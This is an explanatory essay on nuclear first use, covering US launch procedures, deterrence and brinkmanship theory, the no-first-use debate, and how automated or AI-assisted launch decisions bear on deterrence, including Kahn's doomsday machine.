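# Nuclear first use and the automation of nuclear launch decisions: strategy, ethics and evidence

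## How a nuclear launch is decided, and what could be automated

Nuclear first use means being the first side in a conflict to use a nuclear weapon, on any scale. The United States did so in August 1945, when it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. People have asked when first use might be rational or right for as long as the weapons have existed. A newer question is what would change if a machine took over part or all of the decision. A common fear is that automation would remove human judgement from the most consequential choice a state can make. How far that fear is justified depends on how much room the present arrangements leave for judgement, and at which points.

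Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on high alert on ballistic missiles. The basis for these estimates has become weaker because New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

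### The basic terms

A first strike is a large first use of nuclear weapons meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can launch them. Firing hundreds of warheads at a country's missile silos, bomber bases and submarine ports would be a first strike, while firing one small weapon at a tank column would only be first use. A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a first strike and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Missile submarines are the standard example, since an attacker cannot destroy submarines it cannot find. No first use is a government's pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. China has made this pledge. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, notes that the United States never has.

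Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs its gain. It works when, for example, a government decides not to invade a neighbour because it expects to lose its own cities in return. Compellence means using a threat to make another state do something, or undo what it has done. For example, in October 1962 the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles it had already put in Cuba.

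A threat of retaliation deters only if the state could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is meant to preserve that ability. It consists of the sensors, links, procedures and people through which a state detects a nuclear attack and orders a launch. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components in the American system and describe its governing rule as "always/never", meaning that the forces must always be able to carry out a presidential order and must never launch without one or by accident. These demands conflict because every added safeguard against a mistaken launch is also something an attack could disrupt.

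### Who decides

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a National Security Council paper of 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may consult anyone but needs nobody's agreement. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Other states have different arrangements. India and Pakistan, for instance, each have a command authority with collective oversight, led by the prime minister, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. Outsiders know the American procedure in the most detail.

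Presidents have at times delegated the power to launch in advance. From 1957 to 1968, Knight-Boyle reports, standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" included instructions for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended significant revisions, and he made them. The last formal delegation of this kind appears to have ended in 1992. Furtherance had much the same structure as an automated launch, although it did not depend on a computer, because people decided in advance and in general terms how to respond, and a later event would trigger that response.

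### From detection to launch

The political scientist Peter Feaver, quoted by Knight-Boyle, distinguishes launch decisions in which the military wakes up the president from those in which the president wakes up the military. Cold War planners built the system around the first kind, and most of the published timings concern it. The fullest minute-by-minute schedule is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer. Blair assumed a Russian missile attack and counted the minutes from the missiles' launch.

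**Detection.** After about one minute, infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines. The data go at once to several centres, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) and the Pentagon's war room.

**Assessment.** By minute 4, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM must state their confidence that the threat is real: none, medium or high. Ground radars can check the satellite data, but only from about minute 10, when the missiles are in mid-flight. Both are used because they work on different physical principles, so a single source of error is unlikely to affect both. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted STRATCOM manual from 2011, which newer rules may have replaced. The manual divides warning into detection (picking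 out a launch from noise such as solar glare), discrimination (deciding whether it threatens anyone who matters to the United States) and notification. According to the manual, staff can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero.

The manual also sets two standards for missile reports. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. For an attack on North America, the manual leaves "little room for error". The same satellites serve both purposes. For regional warnings, an operator must normally take two separate actions to release a missile report, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

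**Conference.** If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president between minutes 4 and 9 and dial in whichever advisers they can reach. The STRATCOM commander then has roughly a minute to brief the president on the threat, the response options and their consequences. In Blair's account the other advisers just listen unless the president asks for their views, and in exercises and real events some have failed to join the call in time. The options come from a book of prepared strike plans, which a military aide carries in the briefcase known as the "football". Planners can write a new option during a crisis, but only a small one in the time available.

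**Order and authentication.** Around minute 17 the president names an option, and the war room asks for a code from the "biscuit", a card the president keeps. The code only proves who is speaking and does not unlock any weapon. By minute 20 the war room has sent a message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time, the unlock codes and a second set of authentication codes. Blair adds that he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

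**Execution.** The crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and each crew votes to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would go ahead even if six of the ten officers refused. A submarine launch takes four people and about 15 minutes from receipt of the order. On Blair's schedule, the American land-based missiles launch between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

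Many people are in this chain, but few of them have the job of asking whether a launch is wise. The crews check that the order is genuine, and the warning teams judge whether an attack is under way. One person decides whether to respond, with little time to do so.

Sources disagree about how long the president would have to decide. Blair's schedule allows about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates of under ten. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, says "at best 2-3 minutes", after subtracting the time it takes to establish that the attack is real. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, start with a flight time of just under 30 minutes and subtract 2 minutes to launch land-based missiles or 12 to launch from submarines, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning, communication and decision together.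 Much of the spread probably comes from how each source divides the same half-hour. No one has timed a real case. All of these figures assume missiles launched from Russian territory. Missiles from submarines near the American coast might arrive in half the time, which on Blair's schedule would be while the president was still deliberating.

The decision is rushed because of one option, launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. It was originally meant to get the land-based missiles out of their silos before an attack destroyed them. Waiting for detonations would make the attack certain rather than probable, but the state would lose whatever the attack destroyed. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes*, an explainer on the procedure, argues that the United States no longer needs launch on warning, because most of its deployed weapons are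 on submarines at sea that such an attack could not reach. Defenders of the option, whose case the Congressional Research Service summarises, reply that the president is free to delay anyway and is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that keeping both choices open strengthens deterrence. The submarine argument is strong for the missiles but weaker for the command system, which an attack could also damage and without which the submarines might get no order.

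Under launch on warning, a state could also use nuclear weapons first without meaning to, by launching in response to a false report of an attack. Sensors and operators have produced such reports before.

A president who orders nuclear first use is not responding to an incoming nuclear attack, so the decision has no fixed deadline. The order would still pass through the same war room and the same crews, but the people there would have time to ask for reasons. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know why he was having the conversation at all, and whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. The usual argument for automation is that people are too slow to respond to an attack. That argument has little force for a deliberate first use, because the state planning the strike chooses when to launch it.

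### What machines do now, and what they could take over

Decision support is software that filters or summarises information, or recommends actions, while a human formally makes the decision. An automated launch system, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. The two would enter the decision chain at different points.

| Step | Now | What decision support would add | What automated launch would replace |
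|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars register launches and pass on the data; operators monitor them | Software that combines more sensors and sorts real warheads from decoys | Very little |
| Assessment | Computers predict impact areas; duty teams state their confidence | A machine estimate that the attack is real | The teams' judgement |
| Conference | Officers brief; the president deliberates | Summaries, forecasts, a comparison of options | The conference |
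| Order | The president picks an option | A recommended option and fresher target lists | The president's choice at that moment |
| Authentication | Staff and crews compare codes | Little | The human comparison of codes |
| Execution | Crews enter the plan and turn keys | Quicker retargeting | The crews, if the system can fire the missiles directly |

An automated system need not include everything in the last column. The Soviet Perimeter system, for example, automated parts of the chain and kept people in others. Somebody also has to decide to switch such a system on, but they make that decision earlier, before anyone knows the facts of the case.

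Military writers describe the remaining human role as being in, on or out of the loop. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* uses the US Defense Department's definition, under which a human is in the loop when the weapon system needs a human operator to select and authorise the targets. A human on the loop can stop an automated action but does not have to approve it. With a human out of the loop, no one can intervene. A human on the loop has limited control over nuclear missiles, because nobody can call a missile back and any objection must come before launch.

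Decision support leaves the president in the loop by any of these definitions, but they do not settle whether it would weaken the president's judgement or better inform it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress to make it worse. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, worries less about automated launch, which he thinks governments understand well and can rule out fairly easily, than about software in the intelligence and conventional systems that feed into the decision. Its output could reach the president in a briefing that does not identify it as a machine's. A president with seven minutes to decide could hardly find out how a program arrived at "high confidence", but could do little to audit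 a human warning team either. If software combined sensor data better, fewer false alarms might reach the president.

It is hard to establish how far automation has gone, because every nuclear-armed state keeps its command system secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning already contributes to many such systems. They report the working assumption that it serves mainly in maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and stays out of launch authority, targeting and crisis decision support. Shanahan saw no evidence in September 2025 that any state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration is under way. They cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic with American nuclear weapons laboratories, but this is weak evidence, because research and risk testing at a laboratory do not show that AI is used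 in warning centres. Their better evidence is a 2025 statement to Congress by General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, who called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority over nuclear use. Cotton's statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's remark, unless Shanahan meant "directly" in a very narrow sense.

The evidence on the larger questions is indirect because no war has been fought with nuclear weapons on both sides, and the only first use was against a country that had none. Nobody can count how often launch on warning prevents an attack or causes one, or compare wars in which a machine decided with wars in which a person did. People rely instead on deterrence theory and moral argument, the declared doctrines of governments and their conduct in past crises, the record of false alarms, and the behaviour of automated systems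 already in service. More recently, researchers have added experiments and war games with human players, and simulations in which language models play the leaders.

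## Why a state might use nuclear weapons first: the strategic theory

Strategists give two main reasons why a government might use nuclear weapons first. One is pre-emption, in which a government believes the enemy is about to strike and attacks before it can, usually with a first strike on the enemy's nuclear forces. The other is coercion, in which a government that is losing a conventional war explodes one or a few weapons to frighten the other side into stopping. Nuclear forces that can survive an attack remove most of the reason for pre-emption, but a government that has them may still turn to coercion if its army is collapsing.

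### Pre-emption and the fear of surprise attack

The standard account of pre-emption comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980) opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may fear that the burglar will shoot, the burglar may expect the householder to shoot out of that fear, and so on.

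A government that fears a nuclear attack can expect to lose less by striking first if it thinks the attack is likely enough. Suppose it expects to lose C1 if it strikes first, because the enemy will retaliate with its surviving weapons, C2 if the enemy strikes first, and nothing if neither strikes. Let p be the government's estimate of the chance that the enemy will attack if the government waits. Its expected loss is then p × C2 if it waits and C1 if it strikes, whatever the enemy intended. Striking first therefore has the smaller expected loss when p × C2 is greater than C1, or equivalently when p is greater than C1/C2.

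If C1 is 60 and C2 is 100, the threshold is 60%. A government that puts the chance of attack at 50% should wait, and one that puts it at 70% should strike. Suppose the enemy then moves most of its missiles to submarines, so that a first strike would destroy few of them and the retaliation would be nearly as bad as being attacked. C1 rises to 95 and the threshold to 95%, so the government would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking made sense. If C1 equals C2, striking is not worth considering unless an attack is certain. Strategists call this crisis stability, meaning that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis.

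In his own, more general rule, Schelling compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from wrongly failing to attack. The rule reduces to C1/C2 if a state that strikes first suffers the same loss whether or not the enemy was about to launch.

Schelling found that the chain of "he thinks that I think" does not by itself raise p from a small worry to a large one, so long as both sides calculate coolly and know the same facts. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through madness or accident. Both hold fire if that chance is 20% on each side, and both attack at once if it is 80%. The basic danger is either enough to justify a strike or too small, in which case neither side has any further reason to worry about the other's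 worries.

Fear can compound in other ways, though. The burglar and the householder may make each other nervous, and nervous people are more likely to pull a trigger. Schelling also described a version that doesn't depend on nervousness. A government that grows more worried can tell its warning staff to accept weaker evidence of an attack. It is then less likely to miss a real attack and more likely to launch on a false one. The enemy now has more to fear and may relax its own standard of evidence, which gives the first government more to fear. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but together they put both sides in more danger. Schelling calculated that if the two sides were equally unlikely to attack on purpose and had to have identical warning systems, their best bargain would be to have none. He saw that they could hardly enforce such a bargain, because neither can observe the rule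 the other uses to interpret its signals. The American satellite manual allows regional missile warnings to be released more quickly in a crisis, which is a small adjustment of this sort.

This is why strategists care whether weapons can survive an attack. Two states that can each destroy the other are not necessarily safe, because the outcome may depend on who strikes first. They are much safer if both have a second-strike capability, meaning that each can still retaliate after being attacked. In a magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling asked for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights flash. By the same logic, he concluded that Americans should be glad if Soviet missile submarines were also impossible to find. A Soviet government that did not fear for its own forces would have less reason to strike, so the United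 States would have less reason to fear a strike.

The same reasoning can favour more weapons over fewer. Schelling supposed that each attacking missile had an even chance of destroying one on the ground, and that the defender needed 100 survivors to retaliate effectively. The attacker would then need just over 200 missiles against a defender with 200, more than 800 against one with 400, and more than 2,400 against one with 800. He did not think this simplified model was a strong argument for arms races. The model also leaves out missiles with several warheads, which favour the attacker because each warhead could destroy a separate silo.

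### Using a nuclear weapon to avoid losing a war

A state that uses nuclear weapons first to coerce an enemy does so because its conventional forces are weaker. NATO was in this position for most of the Cold War. *Credible Commitments*, a set of notes on the theory of threats, describes the Red Army as so much stronger than NATO's forces that a general war over Western Europe would almost certainly have driven the United States to use nuclear weapons. The balance of forces has since changed. The political scientists Lieber and Press argue that many countries now rely on nuclear weapons to make up for weak conventional forces, and cite Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine.

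The difficulty with such a threat is credibility, the target's belief that the state making it would carry it out. When only the United States could destroy cities with nuclear weapons, its promise to use them to defend Germany was easy to believe. Once the Soviet Union could retaliate, an American president who kept the promise might lose American cities over a German one, so a Soviet leader might reasonably conclude that the president would back down. The problem is worst for extended deterrence, which means threatening retaliation for an attack on an ally, but a state defending itself has it too, because using nuclear weapons over a lost province could cost it its capital as well.

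Schelling argued that a state could make its threat believable by leaving something to chance. If one person in a rowing boat says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water", the other will not believe it. Rocking the boat makes the threat believable, because the boat may tip over even if neither of them wants it to. A government can do the same in a crisis by taking steps that make a general war more likely without choosing to start one, such as sending troops into a disputed area or using a new kind of weapon. Neither side then fully controls what follows. Schelling's purest example was a sealed box with a roulette wheel that might start a war on any given day, an idea that leads directly to arguments about automated launch.

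Brinkmanship means coercing an opponent by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. *Cuban Missile Crisis Brinkmanship* (2023) describes it as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control" that reduces an enormous threat to a usable size by making it probable rather than certain.

Suppose the target of such a threat is fighting for something worth 50 to it, and would lose 1,000 in an all-out nuclear war. It loses 50 if it gives way, while its expected loss from holding out is r × 1,000, where r is the chance that the crisis ends in all-out war. It should therefore give way once r exceeds 50/1,000, or 5%. The target would not believe a threat of certain war, but a government in desperate trouble might really create a 5% risk.

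The threatener runs the same risk. If it values the stake at 80 and would also lose 1,000 in a disaster, it can bear a risk of up to 8%, and it should prevail at a risk between 5% and 8%. If it values the stake at only 30, it should give up at 3%, before its opponent does. The threatener gains nothing from creating more risk than it needs to make the target yield, and it has to bear the extra risk too. Risk also accumulates over time. Schelling imagined a crisis with a 1% chance of disaster in each week that the target fails to comply. In the example above, a target that expected the pressure to last six weeks or more should give way at once, because the total risk over six weeks is nearly 6%.

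Neither side knows how much the other has at stake, so each has a reason to push a little further to find out, and to exaggerate how much it cares. If both knew, the contest would be harmless, because the side with less at stake could see that it was going to lose and give way immediately.

In this scheme, using a nuclear weapon first rocks the boat very hard. Schelling wrote that a limited nuclear strike harms its victim in two ways. It directly causes death, destruction and humiliation, and it raises the chance of total war. A losing side may strike mainly to raise that chance. Schelling wrote that such a side may aim to hold the risk of all-out war at a moderate level above zero, rather than to make sure that the war stays limited. He added that he was mentioning these possibilities, not proposing them. He also thought it prudent to threaten a risk of all-out war rather than a certainty,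 because a government that threatens a one-in-twenty chance and is defied still has a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding it.

Herman Kahn, another strategist who worked at RAND, pictured escalation as a ladder instead. The ladder in his *On Escalation* (1965) has 44 rungs, from a political crisis at the bottom to "spasm" war at the top, when both sides fire everything they have. The threshold of nuclear use is about halfway up. Certain gaps between rungs, such as the one before any nuclear use, are wide enough for both sides to recognise, and fighting might stop there. A state can seek an advantage by climbing a rung or threatening to. It has escalation dominance if it would win at the next rung up, so that the enemy must either accept defeat at the present level or climb to a worse one.

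Kahn's and Schelling's accounts of escalation lead to different advice. On Kahn's ladder, governments mostly choose each step, and it matters a great deal who is stronger on the next one. Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the edge, where a person may slip despite every effort not to. In his account, even a weak state can win if it is willing to bear more risk than its opponent.

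Powell, a political scientist who built mathematical models of crises, tried to bring military strength back into Schelling's account. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he argues that strength is almost absent from the usual accounts mainly because theorists assumed it away. Leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off that Powell builds into his model, in which using more force improved their chances in the fighting but made escalation more likely. One of his main results is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the outcome. On this reasoning, a state with a weak army has a motive to keep the risk of escalation high, because the stronger side then cannot safely use all its strength. The model also covers the stability-instability paradox, the idea that two states confident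 of avoiding all-out nuclear war may feel freer to fight smaller wars.

Later work examines the same trade-off. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional war, fought over a disputed asset, that may turn into a nuclear exchange by accident. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success, if it can achieve that success without escalating further than it wants. If so, a state with good conventional options has less need to threaten nuclear use.

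### Can a nuclear war stay limited?

A government that is losing a war would be foolish to fire even one nuclear weapon if all-out war were certain to follow. Strategists have argued for decades about how likely such escalation is.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist, was among the best-known sceptics. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that once both sides have a second-strike capability, an advantage in limited nuclear fighting is worth little, because the losing side can always escalate again and neither side can be sure where the fighting would stop. Four former American officials, Bundy, Kennan, McNamara and Smith, made a similar argument in *Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* (1982). They wrote that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect any use of nuclear weapons, however small, to stay limited, and that the one clear "firebreak"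 lies between conventional war and any nuclear use.

The four cited 25 years of analyses and military exercises that, by their account, had shown that even restrained use of nuclear weapons on a battlefield would do enormous damage to civilians. This is good evidence that a limited nuclear war in Germany would have been terrible for Germans. It is weaker evidence about whether the war would have spread, and on that question they relied mostly on the lack of any reason to be confident that it would stay limited.

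Advocates of limited options reply that an enemy may try limited use whether or not Americans think it wise. Colby, in *The Need for Limited Nuclear Options*, says that planners designed the late Cold War American force to deliver a devastating retaliatory blow under any conditions, and gave much less thought to smaller uses. A president whose only plan is to destroy the enemy's country may well do nothing if the enemy fires one small weapon at an army in the field, and the enemy may count on that. Warden, a defence analyst, examines how an adversary in a regional war would weigh limited nuclear use and how it might hope to win afterwards. The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative American think tank, acknowledges that many Cold War leaders on both sides came to believe that any use of the smaller weapons risked a catastrophic exchange, but treats that belief as open to question.

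A war might stop or escalate after one nuclear explosion. Each government would have a stronger reason than ever to stop, since it would have just seen what was coming. But it would also be frightened, short of information and perhaps out of touch with some of its own forces. Schelling thought the victim of a single limited strike might see no sense in starting an all-out war over it. If the victim hit back in kind, he wrote, the process might taper off or explode.

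The coercive effect that Schelling described depends on the chance that a limited nuclear exchange will escalate out of control. If a government could reliably keep the exchange small, using one small weapon would frighten the enemy only as much as the direct damage did. Anyone who recommends limited first use as a way to coerce therefore cannot also promise that it is safe.

The sceptics do not need to show that escalation is certain. If the stake is worth 50 and all-out war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 10% chance of all-out war is an expected loss of 100, so limited use is not worth the risk. But a regime might expect to lose 300 from conventional defeat, because its leaders would probably be killed. To that regime, the same 10% risk looks acceptable if the strike has a good chance of saving it. Taking the risk would be rational in this narrow sense, even if everyone else found it appalling.

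### Should a state promise not to go first?

A pledge of no first use is meant to reduce both dangers. The government that makes it assures its opponents that they need not strike pre-emptively, and commits itself to finding a way to avoid defeat without using nuclear weapons first.

Bundy and his co-authors proposed in 1982 that NATO study a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. In a letter sending President Reagan an advance copy of their article, two of them stressed that they were urging study, not offering a final judgement. The group thought first use had become more dangerous and less believable as a threat. They argued that an alliance that planned only to retaliate would need surviving second-strike forces and could stop looking for ways to "win" at every level of nuclear war. The money saved could help pay for stronger conventional forces, which would themselves deter an invasion.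 They rejected a weaker promise, not to use nuclear weapons *early* in a war, because exceptions easily become rules.

Their proposal depended on NATO having conventional forces that it trusted, and the four admitted that nobody knew how much would be enough. They expected the cost to be bearable and the political will to be the hard part.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, revived the case in *The Case for No First Use* (2009), when that condition looked much easier to meet. He argued that there were few believable scenarios in which the United States and its allies would lose a major conventional war. He also described what he calls a commitment trap. A president who threatens nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack makes the attack less likely, but comes under pressure to keep his word if it happens anyway. Suppose, using invented figures, that the threat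 halves the chance of a chemical attack, from 10% to 5%, but raises the chance that the president answers one with nuclear weapons from 10% to 40%. The overall chance of nuclear use then doubles, from 1% to 2%. Sagan conceded that a no-first-use pledge would probably weaken deterrence of chemical and biological attacks somewhat, but he complained that governments considered that drawback and ignored the commitment trap.

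#### Allies

West Germany had no nuclear weapons, shared a border with the Soviet bloc and would have been the first battlefield. Several West Germans replied to the four Americans in *Foreign Affairs* that summer. They opposed giving up the option of first use, and repeated this in a later letter to American bishops, published as Crisis Magazine's *A Letter from Germany to U.S. Bishops*. The worry is that an invader who need not fear nuclear weapons can estimate the losses from an invasion and may decide to accept them. The National Interest's *The Case for Retaining the First-Use Doctrine for Nuclear Weapons* argues that a battalion in Poland will not convince Russia that Washington cares deeply about Estonia, but that a remote chance of an American nuclear attack on Russian troops might keep them out.

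Sagan replies that the "nuclear umbrella" contains two promises, and that the United States could stop promising to use nuclear weapons first for an ally while still promising to retaliate if someone used them on that ally. He thinks the narrower promise would be easier to believe. It would be enough only if conventional forces could deter conventional attacks. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) considers no first use a desirable goal but counts its reliance on American conventional superiority among its problems. The Cipher Brief's *The Case for No First Use* argues that a pledge would weaken deterrence of a conventional attack only if adversaries thought the United States unwilling or unable to respond with devastating conventional force. This argument is fairly good for the alliance as a whole but weaker for a small country that a large neighbor might overrun before help arrived.

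#### Credibility and unverifiable promises

A no-first-use pledge cannot be verified, because no inspector can check what a president will do in a war. Michael Quinlan, a British defence official whom Sagan quotes, called such promises "mere window-dressing". The National Institute for Public Policy (2016) argues that Russia and China would have to believe a pledge for it to calm them in a crisis and relieve the pressure to strike first, as its supporters say it would. Two of those supporters, Kimball and Reif, had admitted that other countries could never be sure a pledge would be kept.

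Sagan replies that belief is a matter of degree and that a government can give others reasons to believe its pledge by taking missiles off high alert, changing its exercises and buying the conventional forces that a real pledge would require. In 1982, after the historian Theodore Draper criticised the idea in The New York Review of Books, a letter to the magazine similarly argued that the pledge would be more than an empty gesture because it would force NATO to abandon its plans for tactical nuclear weapons. A pledge only has to bring the enemy's estimate of the probability of an attack below the pre-emption threshold, C1/C2, not to zero, and visible changes to the forces are more likely to do that than words.

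The two objections also conflict. A pledge that nobody believes does not weaken deterrence, because an invader still has to fear nuclear weapons, and a pledge that the invader does believe can calm a crisis after all. Critics can reply that different audiences may react differently, with nervous allies believing the pledge and suspicious enemies discounting it. That is possible, and it would be the worst outcome, but the claim needs evidence about what particular governments believe.

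A third worry is that future threats may make first use the least bad response. Sagan answers that states have reversed no-first-use pledges before, and that relations with Russia or China would deteriorate slowly enough for the United States to do the same. But an opponent who knows the pledge will last only until relations become bad enough has less reason to rely on it in a crisis.

### Numbers that nobody has measured

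All of these arguments depend on quantities that theorists have had to make up. The pre-emption threshold is C1 divided by C2. If C1 is 60, raising C2 from 100 to 120 lowers the threshold from 60% to 50%, and a government that put the chance of attack at 55% should then strike instead of waiting. In the brinkmanship example, if the loss from disaster is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the target should give way at a risk of 0.5% instead of 5%. No one knows how a real leader would weigh the loss of a province against the destruction of a nation, or whether the leader would use numbers to do so.

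The probabilities are no better known. One RAND study defines first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody will launch a large nuclear attack on an opponent's homeland over some period, such as the next hundred years. The definition is clear, but nobody has the data to estimate that likelihood, and the study describes itself as a think piece. Brinkmanship also assumes that crises carry a real chance of accidental war. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among historians and political scientists, notes that much of American strategic thought rests on that assumption, and cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's warning against arguing about such things in the abstract.

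Past crises provide only limited evidence. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) explains that researchers must decide which cases count, account for the fact that crises do not occur at random, and guess what would have happened otherwise. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with either a small yearly risk or a larger one combined with good luck. Schelling likewise wrote that a person who survives one round of Russian roulette should not conclude that the game is safe.

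Schelling knew that a quick decision may depend on who happens to be in the room. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, an article co-written by the political scientist McDermott, argues that leaders differ in their tolerance of risk and control of their emotions, and that emotion can introduce chance in ways the rational model does not predict. A calm leader and a humiliated one might respond to the same 5% risk in opposite ways. An analyst can calculate what each should do only after making assumptions about that leader's beliefs and view of the possible losses.

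## What deterrence theory says about automated launch

After a nuclear attack, the surviving leaders still have to decide whether to retaliate, and retaliation would not save the people already killed. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) includes a passage in which Kahn wrote that a president whose anger subsides may conclude that revenge makes less sense than making the best of a bad situation. An enemy who expects the president to reason this way has less to fear from attacking. An automated launch system removes that decision, so a state might build one to make its threats easier to believe.

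### Throwing away the steering wheel

Strategists explain the idea with the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. Kahn's *On Escalation*, as quoted in the Globe and Mail's *Who's the chicken in Trump's high-stakes game?*, describes a way to win. The skilful player gets into the car drunk, wears very dark glasses and, once the car is going fast, throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver sees that this car will not swerve, so he must swerve or die. Kahn added that this works only if the other driver is watching and does not throw out his own wheel at the same time.

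In *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on credible commitments, Slantchev (2014) gives a numerical example of a similar game. Two states each choose whether to escalate. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev finds most reasonable for a crisis, each state escalates with 20% probability, so both escalate 4% of the time. Each state loses 0.2 on average.

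Now suppose one state can move first and remove its own option of backing down. The other state will then lose 5 if it escalates and 1 if it backs down, so it backs down. The committed state gains 1 for certain, instead of expecting to lose 0.2, only because it has fewer choices.

Slantchev calls the extreme form of commitment automatic fulfilment, in which a state sets up a system that retaliates by itself and that nobody can stop. This works only if the opponent can see the commitment and the state cannot undo it.

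### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn had already described an extreme version of this idea in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, that could destroy all human life. Its builders would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that monitored hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set the device off. Kahn thought that, barring coding errors, this looked like the ideal way to deter a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would automatically kill himself and his whole population.

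Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. Wohlstetter lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent, which should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is frightening and inexorable, but nobody can control it. Kahn accepted that it would give deterrence the best possible chance of working, but he objected that deterrence might fail anyway, and that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Giving leaders reliable control of the machine would not make it acceptable either, because he did not think governments would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the entire world. He thought most leaders would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack.

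Kahn also imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" to deter lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and a computer well informed about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side to have such a machine.

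Kahn's "Homicide Pact Machine" is closer than the doomsday machine to what people have since proposed. With it, a nuclear attack would automatically lead to the destruction of both countries, each by the other's weapons. Kahn thought it had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a less extreme form, and he called the idea dangerous because some people no longer found it bizarre. An automated system that fires an ordinary arsenal is a machine of this kind. It might not kill everyone on Earth, so Kahn's objection about scale is weaker, but his objection that no one could intervene still fully applies.

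### How automated retaliation could buy time

A machine that retaliates only after nuclear weapons have exploded might make an accidental war less likely. Leaders consider launch on warning because an attack could kill them, or cut them off from their forces, before they gave an order. Suppose a leader thinks there is an even chance that a warning is real. Launching would start a nuclear war if the warning is false, but if it is real and the leader waits, the country may never retaliate. The machine removes much of the danger of waiting, so the leader can wait half an hour, by which time either bombs have exploded or the alarm was false.

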